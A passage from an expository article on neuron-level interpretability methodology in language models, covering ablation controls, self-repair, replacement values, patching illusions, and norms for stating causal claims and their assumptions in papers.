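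Nearly all the differences were close to zero, but a small group of neurons had clearly larger ones. A cutoff of 3.0 gave 91 neurons, which covered the whole board, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other 10. So far the neurons had been identified only by observing their activations, though their labels were much more exact than "French" or "literary".

The researchers next examined the neurons' outgoing weights. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its own cell by nearly the same amount, about 3.0 per unit of activation, and has almost no effect on other cells. The neuron therefore makes the model fill that cell now but doesn't choose the digit. Earlier layers have already done that, since the correct digit ranked first among the nine in 98.8% of cases before the last feed-forward layer.

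They collected 1,000 boards with two naked singles and, for the cell that the model was about to fill, replaced the activation of its neuron or neurons with the average. The score of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the correct digit in the other cell rose by 0.7. The other cell is a good control because it is also a naked single on the same board at the same moment, so general damage to the model would have affected both cells.

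The size of the effect is also consistent with the weights. At 3.0 per unit of activation, a fall of 11.4 corresponds to a total activation of about 3.8, which is plausible for neurons selected with a cutoff of 3.0.

Without examining the weights, researchers could have used the intervention to justify the wrong name. Someone who measured only the correct digit's score might have concluded that the neuron works out which digit belongs in the cell. Measuring the other eight digits' scores would have prevented this mistake, because they should have fallen by about the same amount.

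### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues tested neurons that had no labels, which they matched across models by activation correlation. Pairing Pythia-160M with a GPT-2 model gave 2,672 neurons, about 7% of the 36,864 in Pythia. Setting them to zero made Pythia much worse at predicting text. Zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons from each layer, drawn five times, did far less harm.

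The model depends on some layers more than others, so the random neurons are matched to the selected ones by layer. If most of the selected neurons were in the first layer, where damage affects everything that follows, switching them off could do more harm than switching off a random set spread over the whole model, because of their layer alone. Drawing as many random neurons from each layer as were selected there removes this difference.

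Dravid and colleagues matched only the layers and the number of neurons in their control, so the selected neurons could still be more active than the control neurons. Suppose the selected neurons have an average activation of 5 and typical neurons in the same layer average 0.1. If their outgoing vectors are equally long, setting the selected neurons to zero changes the stream about 50 times as much. Many selection methods favour strongly active neurons, so part of the effect could come from stronger activity. The neurons would still be important, but for a simpler reason. A stricter control would also match the size of what each neuron adds to the stream.

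The number of random draws matters too. If switching off the selected neurons does more harm than switching off any of the random sets, the p-value formula given earlier for shuffled labels gives 0.5 with Le and Li's single draw and 0.17 with five. It takes 19 draws to reach 0.05. Five draws can still be convincing if the selected neurons do many times more harm than any random set. Smaller differences, such as those between Le and Li's Chinese neurons and random ones, need more draws.

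This experiment shows that a group of neurons chosen from activations alone can be important. It can't show that the group has a specific function, because the researchers measured text prediction in general and the group had no label to test.

### Why some labels held and others failed

The table brings the main cases together.

| Neurons | More harm than random neurons? | Harm mainly to the named behaviour? |
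|---|---|---|
| LAPE's English neurons on exams | No | No clear harm |
| Relevance-selected English neurons | Yes | No |
| LAPE's neurons on XQuAD | Not tested | Not tested |
| Literary-style neurons | Not tested | Unclear, because of the style score |
| Agent neurons in GPT-2 Small | Yes | Not tested |
| Transfer neurons | Yes | Not tested |
| Sudoku neurons | Not tested | Yes |
| Neurons matched across models | Yes | No label to test |

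Most of the studies that compared the chosen neurons with random ones found that switching off the chosen neurons did more harm. Evidence that the harm matched the label is much rarer, and only the Sudoku study provides it convincingly. That study had no random control, but this hardly matters, because switching off random neurons would be very unlikely to affect one cell so strongly and leave the other nearly unchanged.

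A narrow task seems to make a neuron's label much easier to test. Kniazev and Fijalkow could say exactly when a neuron should be active and which nine scores it should change. An exam score depends on vocabulary, knowledge, reasoning and the format of the answers, so switching off a neuron that does exactly what its label suggests might not change the score much. Switching it off could also lower the score for a reason unrelated to language. The contrast between XNLI and XQuAD suggests that even two language tasks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

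Selecting neurons by what they contribute seems to be a good way to find important ones. The transfer neurons and the relevance-selected neurons were both chosen this way, and removing either did far more harm than removing random neurons, except for the relevance-selected Chinese set. Such methods can still lead to the wrong label, as the relevance-selected English neurons show. Important neurons can also be found from activations alone, as the agent neurons and the matched neurons were.

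The effect of switching off a neuron is easier to interpret when the neuron is in a late layer. No later layer can respond to a change in the Sudoku model's last feed-forward layer, so the result of the intervention can nearly be predicted from the weights. But a late position doesn't make a neuron's label more likely to be right. The literary-style neurons were in the last third of their model, and their label has little support. The transfer neurons were in the first 20 of 32 layers and were clearly important.

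Controls affect which labelling mistakes get noticed. The 11-point fall that Le and Li found on the English exam would have been harder to judge without the random neurons, and it would have looked like good evidence for "English neurons" without the Vietnamese exam. The literary-style study had neither kind of control, so its result is hard to interpret.

The Sudoku study combined a narrow task, evidence from output weights, a late layer and a good control, so it can't show which of these made the difference. A direct test would compare two equally large groups of neurons from the same layer of a language model, with equally strong preferences for, say, text where the next word is "an". The outgoing weights would promote "an" in only the first group. If removing that group lowered the probability of "an" much more than removing the second did, without affecting other words, that would show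 how much the output weights add to a label based on activations.

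## Reading the result of an intervention

Setting a labelled neuron to zero can give a misleading result, even when the experiment has good controls. The neuron may do something even if the model's score stays the same, and the label may be wrong even if the score falls.

### When removing a neuron changes nothing

In the toy network with neurons A, B and C, removing the bystander B left the score unchanged because the network didn't use it. Removing a neuron that the network does use can give the same result. Suppose we replace B with a neuron D that does the same job as A:

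$$\text{score} = 3\max(A, D) - C$$

When the concept is present, all three neurons are at 1 and the score is 3 − 1 = 2.

| Neurons set to zero | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A | 2 |
| D | 2 |
| A and D | −1 |

Removing either A or D alone has no effect because the other still supplies the maximum. Removing both lowers the score by 3, so someone who removed neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the score.

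Removing neurons two at a time would reveal the redundancy, but a model with 348,160 neurons has about 61 billion pairs. It takes less compute to remove a neuron together with the neurons most closely correlated with it, starting with those whose outgoing vectors point in a similar direction.

Neuroscientists have seen a similar pattern in mice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain area that keeps a planned movement ready during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay.

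A measure can also be too coarse to show an effect. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". Removing a feature that responded selectively to one name lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, from an average of about 3.7. But after Munigety removed fifteen such features at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts, so accuracy alone would have shown almost no effect. These were sparse autoencoder features, but the same problem can arise with neurons.

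The result of an intervention also depends on which tokens are used to measure it. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) scored attention heads in four small models by how much removing them hurt the prediction of the final answer. The models had already stated the answer in their written reasoning, so they predicted it almost perfectly and the scores contained very little signal. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, choosing which heads to remove by these scores lowered accuracy by 28 and 32 points more than choosing them by scores based on the reasoning itself.

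### Self-repair

Removing a component can also change what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, which would give a model an obvious reason to learn backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of self-repair across ordinary training text, even after removing a single attention head, though it was partial and noisy. They traced some of it to a small set of feed-forward neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components add.

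The original toy network shows how this can happen without any backup switching on. A adds 3 to the score and C subtracts 1. Suppose C gets its activation from A. Setting A to zero then sets C to zero as well, and the score falls from 2 to 0 instead of to −1. C has only stopped subtracting, but it seems to have repaired a third of the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the signal for the answer. They then moved these neurons step by step from their normal activations to their activations on a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contributions of later units changed roughly linearly along the way, whereas emergency backups should have done little until the signal was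 nearly gone. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, one such neuron was lowering the model's margin for the right answer by 2.1, out of a total of 9.5, even before the intervention.

This is good evidence for one mechanism, but it comes from a single task and a single token position. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the later units because their output weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. In a well-studied set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, three of the ten heads they could test did not follow the pattern.

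A removal experiment measures a neuron's effect after the rest of the model has responded to the removal. This is the right measure for predicting the effect of removal, but it can understate how much the neuron contributes in a normal run.

### Effects that do not reproduce

A single neuron's effect may also be too small to measure. Mishra tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 250,880 neurons. The test scored neurons by how much removing them worsened the model's prediction of its written reasoning on grade-school maths problems. Mishra ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the data and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

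| Neurons removed together | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The typical effect of one neuron was about 0.00002, while rounding errors alone produced changes of about 0.0001, so ranking neurons by these effects gives mostly noise.

Mishra also concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel each other out, but the evidence for this is weaker. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects added up to a negative number every time, while removing the whole group had a positive effect in 45 cases. The sums were typically about ten times larger than the group effects. If positive and negative effects were cancelling, we would expect the sums to be small and to vary in sign. The consistently negative sums may instead come from a small error repeated in the same direction across the 100 neurons. Mishra also scored the neurons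 with attribution patching, a fast approximation based on gradients. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.65 with rankings from real removals, so it failed the study's own validation check.

A few individual neurons could still matter a lot despite this result. Most neurons have almost no effect on a given task, so their random order dominates the comparison and could hide the few that do. When Mishra removed the 1% of neurons with the highest scores, the prediction error rose by 0.70, compared with at most 0.085 for random groups. Ahmad and colleagues reduced Llama-3-8B's margin on true-or-false questions by 53% by swapping the activation of a single neuron. A researcher who reports a single neuron's effect should measure it on two separate sets of prompts and check that it is larger than the changes caused by rounding.

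### What to put in the neuron's place

Every ablation replaces an activation with some other value, and the choice can change the sign of the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. The difference between them carries the signal, and the midpoint is 4. Ahmad and colleagues describe any replacement value $v$ by a "dose", which for a normal activation $a$ and midpoint $m$ is equal to

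$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the signal, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it would have on the opposite statement.

| Replacement value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | 4 |
| Average over these statements (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from another true statement (5) | 1 | −1 |
| Value from another false statement (3) | −1 | 1 |

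Setting this neuron to zero sends a strong "false" signal on every prompt instead of removing the neuron's signal. This hurts the model's performance on true statements and improves it on false ones, so someone who tested only false statements might conclude that the neuron harms the model's performance. Mean ablation removes the signal here, but only because the average comes from the same kind of statement. If the neuron's average on ordinary web text were 0.5, using that average would be nearly as extreme as using zero.

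The last two rows show resampling, which replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another prompt. If the researcher picks that prompt at random, about half the replacements do nothing and the other half reverse the signal.

In real models, the result of an intervention can depend more on the replacement value than on which neurons are replaced. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced a random half of the neurons in two language models and measured how often the models predicted the next token correctly. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, not feed-forward neurons.

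| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Each neuron's most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Values from random inputs | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Most of these neurons had activations centred near zero, so replacing the activations with zero or with their mean did similar damage. Resampling did much more damage, but the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Values from a carefully matched prompt would probably do less damage.

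The best replacement for a neuron's activation depends on the claim being tested. Swapping in the activation from a matched prompt tests whether the neuron carries the difference between the two prompts. Setting the activation to zero also removes whatever the neuron contributes to both. If the two methods disagree, the researcher should report both results.

### Activations outside their normal range

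An intervention can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) shows that this is common, and that it can activate hidden pathways that happen to give the expected answer. Such a state can occur even if every activation stays within its usual range. Suppose A and D always agree, and a later neuron responds to the difference between them. That neuron is normally silent, but removing A alone would activate it.

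To test ways of detecting this, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed silent on every test prompt, so any effect passing through them had to be artificial. Liu and Chen then changed the residual stream to make the models switch between, for example, "he" and "she". Measuring how unusual the changed stream looked did not help identify the artificial successes. On the pronoun task, the two simplest distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing.

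Liu and Chen had much more success with a different check, in which they held each later neuron within its range from normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring, but the check can miss artificial successes. It detected 80–94% of them when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unusual. Liu and Chen also didn't test zeroing individual neurons, which may push a model further from its normal state.

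### The dispute over patching

Interchange interventions, also called patching, replace an activation with one from another prompt. Researchers can patch a whole neuron or a direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that patching a direction can create an illusion. Their toy network has three units. For an input $x$, the activations are $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first has no connection to the output and the second, though connected, is normally zero.

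Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from a run where it was 5.

| What we patch | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First and second units separately | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Sum of the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch adds 2 to each of the first two units, raising their sum from 1 to 5. This activates the second unit and gives the same output as patching the third, although neither of the first two units normally carries the signal to the output.

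Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the same name task that Munigety used. They searched one feed-forward layer for a direction that would make the model switch names. Patching that direction lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, patching lowered the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference.

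Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion is flawed because the toy network's third unit fails it. When they removed the part of that unit's direction that cannot affect the output, only 20% of the effect remained. Makelov and colleagues, however, rescale the remaining direction to length 1. With that step, the third unit and the misleading sum both keep their full effect, so the test cannot distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy example.

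Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 patch changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. That seems too dismissive. The model originally favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the log odds would reduce that to roughly 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues accept that such directions are common, but see them as facts about the network's geometry rather than illusions.

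In research on neurons, the risk of a misleading result comes from searching for a mixture of neurons that changes the output. Patching whole units never gives the misleading result in the toy network, because each unit gets a value it really had. When Liu and Chen trained such a search on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. Similar caution is warranted when researchers tune a set of neurons or an amplification factor to get the largest effect.

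### General damage and specific effects

Even if the model stays close to its normal state, a fall in the score may have little to do with the label. In Mishra's experiments on attention heads, removing the wrong heads reduced the share of answers in a readable format to 56–64%, so part of the fall in maths scores may have come from the model failing to state its answers properly. Checking the format of the outputs is an easy way to catch this.

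The experiments on language neurons showed why it helps to test other languages and other types of tasks. Researchers can also measure prediction error on unrelated text, because a rise there would suggest wider damage.

Random controls can also mislead when there are only a few of them. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Mishra removed three random early attention heads, one at a time. Two removals changed accuracy by less than 2 points, and the third lowered it by 45 points. An important component can look ordinary, or an ordinary one special, depending on whether the controls happen to include a head like the third.

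In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested specificity on a larger scale, using five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They estimated which 10% of neurons mattered most for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then removed the neurons that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did, depending on the method used to estimate importance. For whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. This is strong evidence that groups of neurons can be specific to a task, though a harder test would compare similar tasks, such as addition and subtraction. The name task was an exception, as removing its neurons didn't affect accuracy on it.

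These groups poorly described how the models handled any particular example. Typically, about 1,000 of the neurons on an example's list were among those shared across the task, but that was only about 4% of the list. Most of the neurons that mattered for one addition problem didn't consistently matter for others, so a neuron could be essential on a few prompts and have almost no average effect.

### From causal relevance to causal role

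If intervening on a neuron has a reproducible and specific effect on a behaviour, the neuron is *causally relevant* to that behaviour. The effect does not establish the neuron's *causal role*, the job it does, because many roles can produce the same effect. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silenced a brain region related to song, it immediately disrupted the birds' singing. When they permanently destroyed the region, the singing got worse but later recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed the circuits that receive signals from the region, so its effect did not isolate the region's own function.

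A transformer's weights don't change during a run, so the model cannot recover as the birds did. The closest equivalent is to remove neurons and then train the model further. If the behaviour returns, the model can produce it without those neurons, but it may have learned a new method.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating a component's proposed role and working out what else should be true if the proposal is right. For example, the hypothetical refusal neuron from earlier combines a sign of harmful content with a sign that the user wants instructions. Switching it off should make the model refuse less often, but so should switching off a neuron that detects harmful content or one that starts an apology. Other tests can distinguish between these roles.

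| Test | Detects harm | Combines the two signs | Starts an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on a news report about a poisoning | High | Low | Low |
| With the neuron off, the model judges whether a request is harmful | Judges worse | No change | No change |
| With the neuron off, the model corrects its own mistake | No change | No change | Apologises less |

If the neuron does combine the two signs, we can also predict where, when and how its effect should appear:

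- The effect should pass through the later neurons that start the refusal. Holding those neurons at their normal activations should cancel the effect of switching this one off.
- Switching the neuron off at the end of the user's request should matter. Switching it off after the model has started a helpful answer should not.
- The opening words of a refusal should become less likely and those of a helpful answer more likely. Within the neuron's normal range, a larger change should have a larger effect.
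- The model's grammar, its factual knowledge and its answers to harmless requests should stay the same.

Predictions about what should stay the same are especially useful because general damage to the model would violate them. Writing the predictions down before running the experiment also helps, since a vague description of a neuron's role can be made to fit almost any result afterwards.

A proposed role should also hold when the prompts are reworded. When Munigety rephrased the prompts in the name task, the selected features affected the output considerably less, even where they still responded to the same names. Checking only the activations would not have revealed this.

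## Stating the claim and its limits in print

Many readers see only a paper's title and abstract, so even a careful experiment can mislead them if its description is too strong. Overstatement seems common, judging by the pilot audit by Joshi and colleagues described earlier. A second audit from 2026 examined whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims.

### An audit of causal claims

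In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers on the inner workings of neural networks. They looked for *identification assumptions*, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to establish a causal claim. Suppose removing some neurons lowers a model's score on a French exam, and a researcher concludes that the model uses these neurons to process French. That conclusion assumes that the exam mainly measures French and that the removal didn't disturb unrelated parts of the model.

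None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed some of them, and four stated none. Lin and Liu also checked whether papers relied instead on a *validation metric*, a number used to judge how well a finding holds up. In the French example, the researcher would present the fall in the exam score as if it settled what the neurons do. Five papers relied fully on such a metric, and three relied on one partly. The other two were critiques of interpretability methods.

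Only one person coded these ten papers, so Lin and Liu had two people independently code a set of 30. The table shows how often the two agreed. It also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What type of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
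| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could prove the claim wrong? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation metric stand in for the assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders found no section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of them used a validation metric instead, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

Lin and Liu call the absence of such sections their robust finding, but in the larger audit it means very little. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They would probably have found no such sections even if every paper had one, because abstracts rarely mention them. Lin and Liu defend the use of abstracts on the grounds that readers see them most. That is a good reason to check abstracts for overstated claims, but abstracts still don't show what the main text contains.

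The coders also had trouble deciding what counts as disclosure. They agreed on 17 of the 30 papers, compared with about 13 expected by chance. In a later recoding of the same papers, kappa on this question was only 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, because it shows that current papers don't state their assumptions clearly. The disagreement could equally come from an unclear coding rule, or from asking people to judge papers they hadn't read in full.

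Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the smaller audit deliberately, and they acknowledge that the results therefore can't show how common the problem is across the field. None of the ten was a purely observational study, the kind in which a neuron's label is most likely to go beyond the evidence. They also misdescribe one of the few neuron studies in the sample, saying that Huang and colleagues ablated single neurons in GPT-2 XL. That study instead swapped activations between prompts, mostly for groups of neurons. One of the assumptions Lin and Liu list for it, that ablation removes everything the model represents about a concept, therefore doesn't apply.

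Still, anyone can check the ten papers for a section on assumptions, and several of them are very influential. Listing assumptions was probably not an established habit in this field.

### Where researchers put their caveats

Researchers often acknowledge limits, but a caveat helps only readers who reach it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* states its caveat prominently. The abstract says that the selected neurons are not uniquely localised, and the results section repeats the point when it introduces three neurons that recurred across datasets or models: "We do not claim these neurons uniquely encode a hallucination mechanism." The abstract is less careful about causation. It reports statistically significant effects beyond those of random neurons, but the study's test didn't show this.

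Enkhbayar also puts the main caveat of the literary style study in the abstract, which notes the gap between correlation and causal necessity. The introduction is worded less cautiously, and asks which neurons are "responsible for literary style". Enkhbayar examined the passages that most activated the top neurons and found that some responded to short words such as "said" and "took", and others to commas and conjunctions between clauses. "Short-word neurons" would have been a more modest and better name for the first group.

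Anthropic included a similar caveat in a summary of its work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Feedbagel reproduces the summary in *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders*. Anthropic reports that manipulating features for deception, bias and other harmful behaviour changes the model's output, then adds that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". Lin and Liu coded Anthropic's 2024 paper on these features as having no explicit statement of its assumptions. They may have read a version with different wording, but many people would count this caveat as at least a partial disclosure.

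Other caveats come much later. Vaddi and Vaddi report in their abstract that hallucination detectors transfer poorly between subjects, but they don't mention that changing the selected neurons had no significant effect until near the end of the discussion. In the limitations section, they add that the transfer results do "not constitute causal proof". They still warn in the conclusion that suppressing the wrong neurons can be "actively counterproductive", although suppressing neurons from a different subject changed the hallucination rate by 0.01 percentage points in their own experiment.

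Le and Li's clearest warning is against "over-interpreting neuron-level findings as definitive causal explanations of language behavior", but they put it in the ethics statement, where few readers would look for it. In their limitations section, they call switching neurons off a relatively coarse intervention. Yet in the title they describe the work as a "causal relevance analysis" of "language-specific neurons", and their results support the second phrase less well than the first.

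*Language Arithmetics* (2025) steers models towards particular languages by adding to the activations of selected neurons. It concludes that these neurons "encode meaningful linguistic features", but acknowledges in its limitations section that it looked mainly at isolated neurons and that languages may be represented across larger networks. The steering results support the claim that the neurons influence which language a model writes in, but "encode" suggests that the information is in those neurons in particular.

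A limitations section can also leave out the most important limit. Mondal and colleagues list their restricted range of languages and datasets, their exclusion of attention layers, and their use of Wikipedia text to set the replacement activations, but they don't mention the missing comparison with random neurons on the question-answering task. Their title calls the neurons language-specific, and their most important caveat about that label is in the results section, where they write that the neurons are "not purely language-dependent" and also contribute to the task.

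### Caveats in observational work

Studies that only record activations need these caveats most, since they have no intervention to correct a misleading label. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted all the neurons in three Qwen2.5 models into groups that tended to be active on the same prompts. A language model then read the prompts that most activated each group and suggested a name, such as "Algorithmic Programming". The paper has no limitations section.

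Yu and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in their title. In the largest model, a classifier given only the average activity of 15 groups of neurons could sort new prompts into seven categories with 82% accuracy, so the groups carry information about the type of prompt. But they didn't test whether the model uses a group to perform the function the group is named after. The word "decoupled" is also misleading, because their algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups would share no neurons in any model.

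Yu and colleagues state their assumption as an intuition. They write that "a high activation magnitude implies that a neuron has a significant impact" on how the model processes a prompt. But they then rescale each neuron's activations relative to its own average and spread, so a neuron whose activations are always tiny can score as high as one whose activations are large. Even if the assumption were true of the raw activations, it wouldn't justify the score.

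In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) recorded which neurons were active on French and Chinese sentences with words from other languages mixed in. The sets of active neurons overlapped slightly more between the French-based mixtures than between the Chinese-based ones, by 0.004 to 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that similarities between languages and scripts, "rather than training data composition, drive neuron activation patterns". In the abstract, they also write that these similarities "impact processing".

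A causal verb is sometimes justified in an observational study. Researchers choose the inputs, so if two texts differ only in script, researchers can say the script caused a difference in activations. However, French and Chinese mixtures also differ in vocabulary, grammar and how the model splits them into tokens. The comparison with training data is weaker still, because the three models also differed in other ways. Trinley and colleagues are more careful about a separate analysis of the models' intermediate predictions. In the results section, they note that English was still dominant and that the apparent use of several languages needs careful interpretation.

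*SelectInfer* (2026), which is about running language models on small devices, shows how quickly the verbs can change. The researchers listed the 40% of neurons that were most active on different sets of prompts. Lists from the same task overlapped by 59–70%, and lists from different tasks by 24–26%. If overlap means the neurons on both lists divided by the neurons on either, two random lists would overlap by

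$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.6} = 25\%$$

The lists therefore seem to depend on the task. The overlaps show only that different neurons are active on different datasets, yet the researchers call these neurons "responsible for" processing task-specific information and say that they "drive performance".

Researchers can also keep a name after finding evidence against what it implies. Griffiths and Musolesi found that removing their "Location" and "Manner" neurons had little or no effect on performance on questions about where or how something happened. They suggest that the model may have no specialised neurons for these roles. The names are technically correct because the paper defines them by selectivity, but someone who saw "Location neurons" in a table could easily miss that definition.

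### A proposed disclosure norm

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers are expected to explain the assumptions behind their causal claims. The examples here apply the requirements to neurons.

1. The abstract must make clear whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association. "These neurons underlie the model's French" is too vague, because readers could take it either way.
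2. If the claim is causal, the abstract must name the strategy that supports it, such as removing the neurons and comparing the result with the removal of random ones.
3. The main text must have a numbered list of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each. One might be that the French exam mainly measures knowledge of French.
4. For each core assumption, the researchers must test it, show how the results change when it fails, or state what finding would count against it. They could give the same exam in English.
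5. The paper must discuss how its conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false. If the English score fell just as much, the neurons might be involved in answering multiple-choice questions.

Lin and Liu aren't entirely consistent about the fourth requirement, since their introduction asks researchers to test only one core assumption. This weaker requirement seems more realistic, provided researchers choose the assumption most likely to fail.

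A localisation claim often depends on the assumption that no other neurons could do the same job. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a direct test of this assumption. The researchers select 12 neurons and measure the effect of intervening on each of the 4,096 possible subsets. They then look for two subsets that have no neurons in common and each have a large effect, which would show that neither subset is unique. They repeat the analysis with "large" defined as 30%, 50% and 70% of the whole group's effect to show how much the answer depends on the cutoff. The test could still miss alternatives among the neurons outside the 12.

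### The case against the norm

Intervening on many neurons takes a lot of compute, but stating an assumption takes much less work than testing it, and the fourth requirement lets researchers say what would count against an assumption instead of testing it. Some tests also take little compute. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* states that each of its five diagnostics needs at most one extra round of fitting a probe. That estimate is too low, because the paper's stability check fits at least five probes and its intervention check requires running the model again. But refitting a probe on stored activations usually takes little compute compared with recording them.

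A more serious worry is that researchers could paste the same list of assumptions into every paper. Judging by existing limitations sections, many would. A sentence saying that a study covered only two models and a few languages is easy to write and rarely changes how anyone reads the results. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, but reviewers may find this difficult, given how often Lin and Liu's own coders disagreed. Researchers would find it harder to rely on stock phrases if they had to name one specific result that would make them withdraw the label.

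Other critics might say that interpretability is closer to engineering than to causal science, and that a method can be useful even if nobody has identified a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues mention several such successes, including concepts from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve and steering methods that make a model refuse requests. Lin and Liu reply that the norm covers only papers that use causal language. An engineer who has built a good hallucination detector can call it a detector and skip the list of assumptions. This seems right, but it means the norm would do little about observational studies whose labels imply a cause without stating one, so the first requirement matters most for those studies.

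### Verbs and the evidence they need

Much of the overstatement in these papers comes from the choice of a single verb or noun. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to justify some common wordings, where X is a property or behaviour.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "is more active on X than on Y" | Recordings on X and Y |
| "predicts X" | Recordings on new inputs, with a check against chance |
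| "responds to X" | Recordings on inputs that differ only in X |
| "affects X" | An intervention, compared with the same change to random neurons |
| "affects X specifically" | The same intervention, with other behaviours measured too |
| "is necessary for X" | X stops when the neuron's signal is removed, on all the kinds of input the claim covers |
| "computes X" | Interventions on the neuron's inputs, the neuron itself and the components that use its output |
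| "is *the* X neuron" | Evidence for its role, plus a search for other neurons that do the same job |

"Encodes" and "represents" are more ambiguous. Some researchers use them to mean only that a probe could recover the information from the activations. Others, including Joshi and colleagues, require more for "represents". Writing either "the activations contain information about X" or "the model uses this information" is clearer.

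"Drives", "controls" and "is responsible for" suggest that the neuron accounts for most of the behaviour. A researcher who has measured an effect can state its size instead.

Some recent papers state their claims and limits well. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists five levels of claim: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. It claims an intervention effect for five attention heads in GPT-2, because removing them had a larger effect than removing matched controls and the result held on new data. It doesn't claim a specific causal contribution, because the evidence that the effect was specific to one task was inconsistent.

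*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) makes the distinction in its methods section, which defines two scores for neurons, here meaning coordinates of an attention head's output. One score measures how removing a neuron changes the probability of the right answer, and the other measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about the type of question. Next to the second formula, the paper explains that this score involves no intervention and can therefore disagree with the first.

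### A worked rewrite

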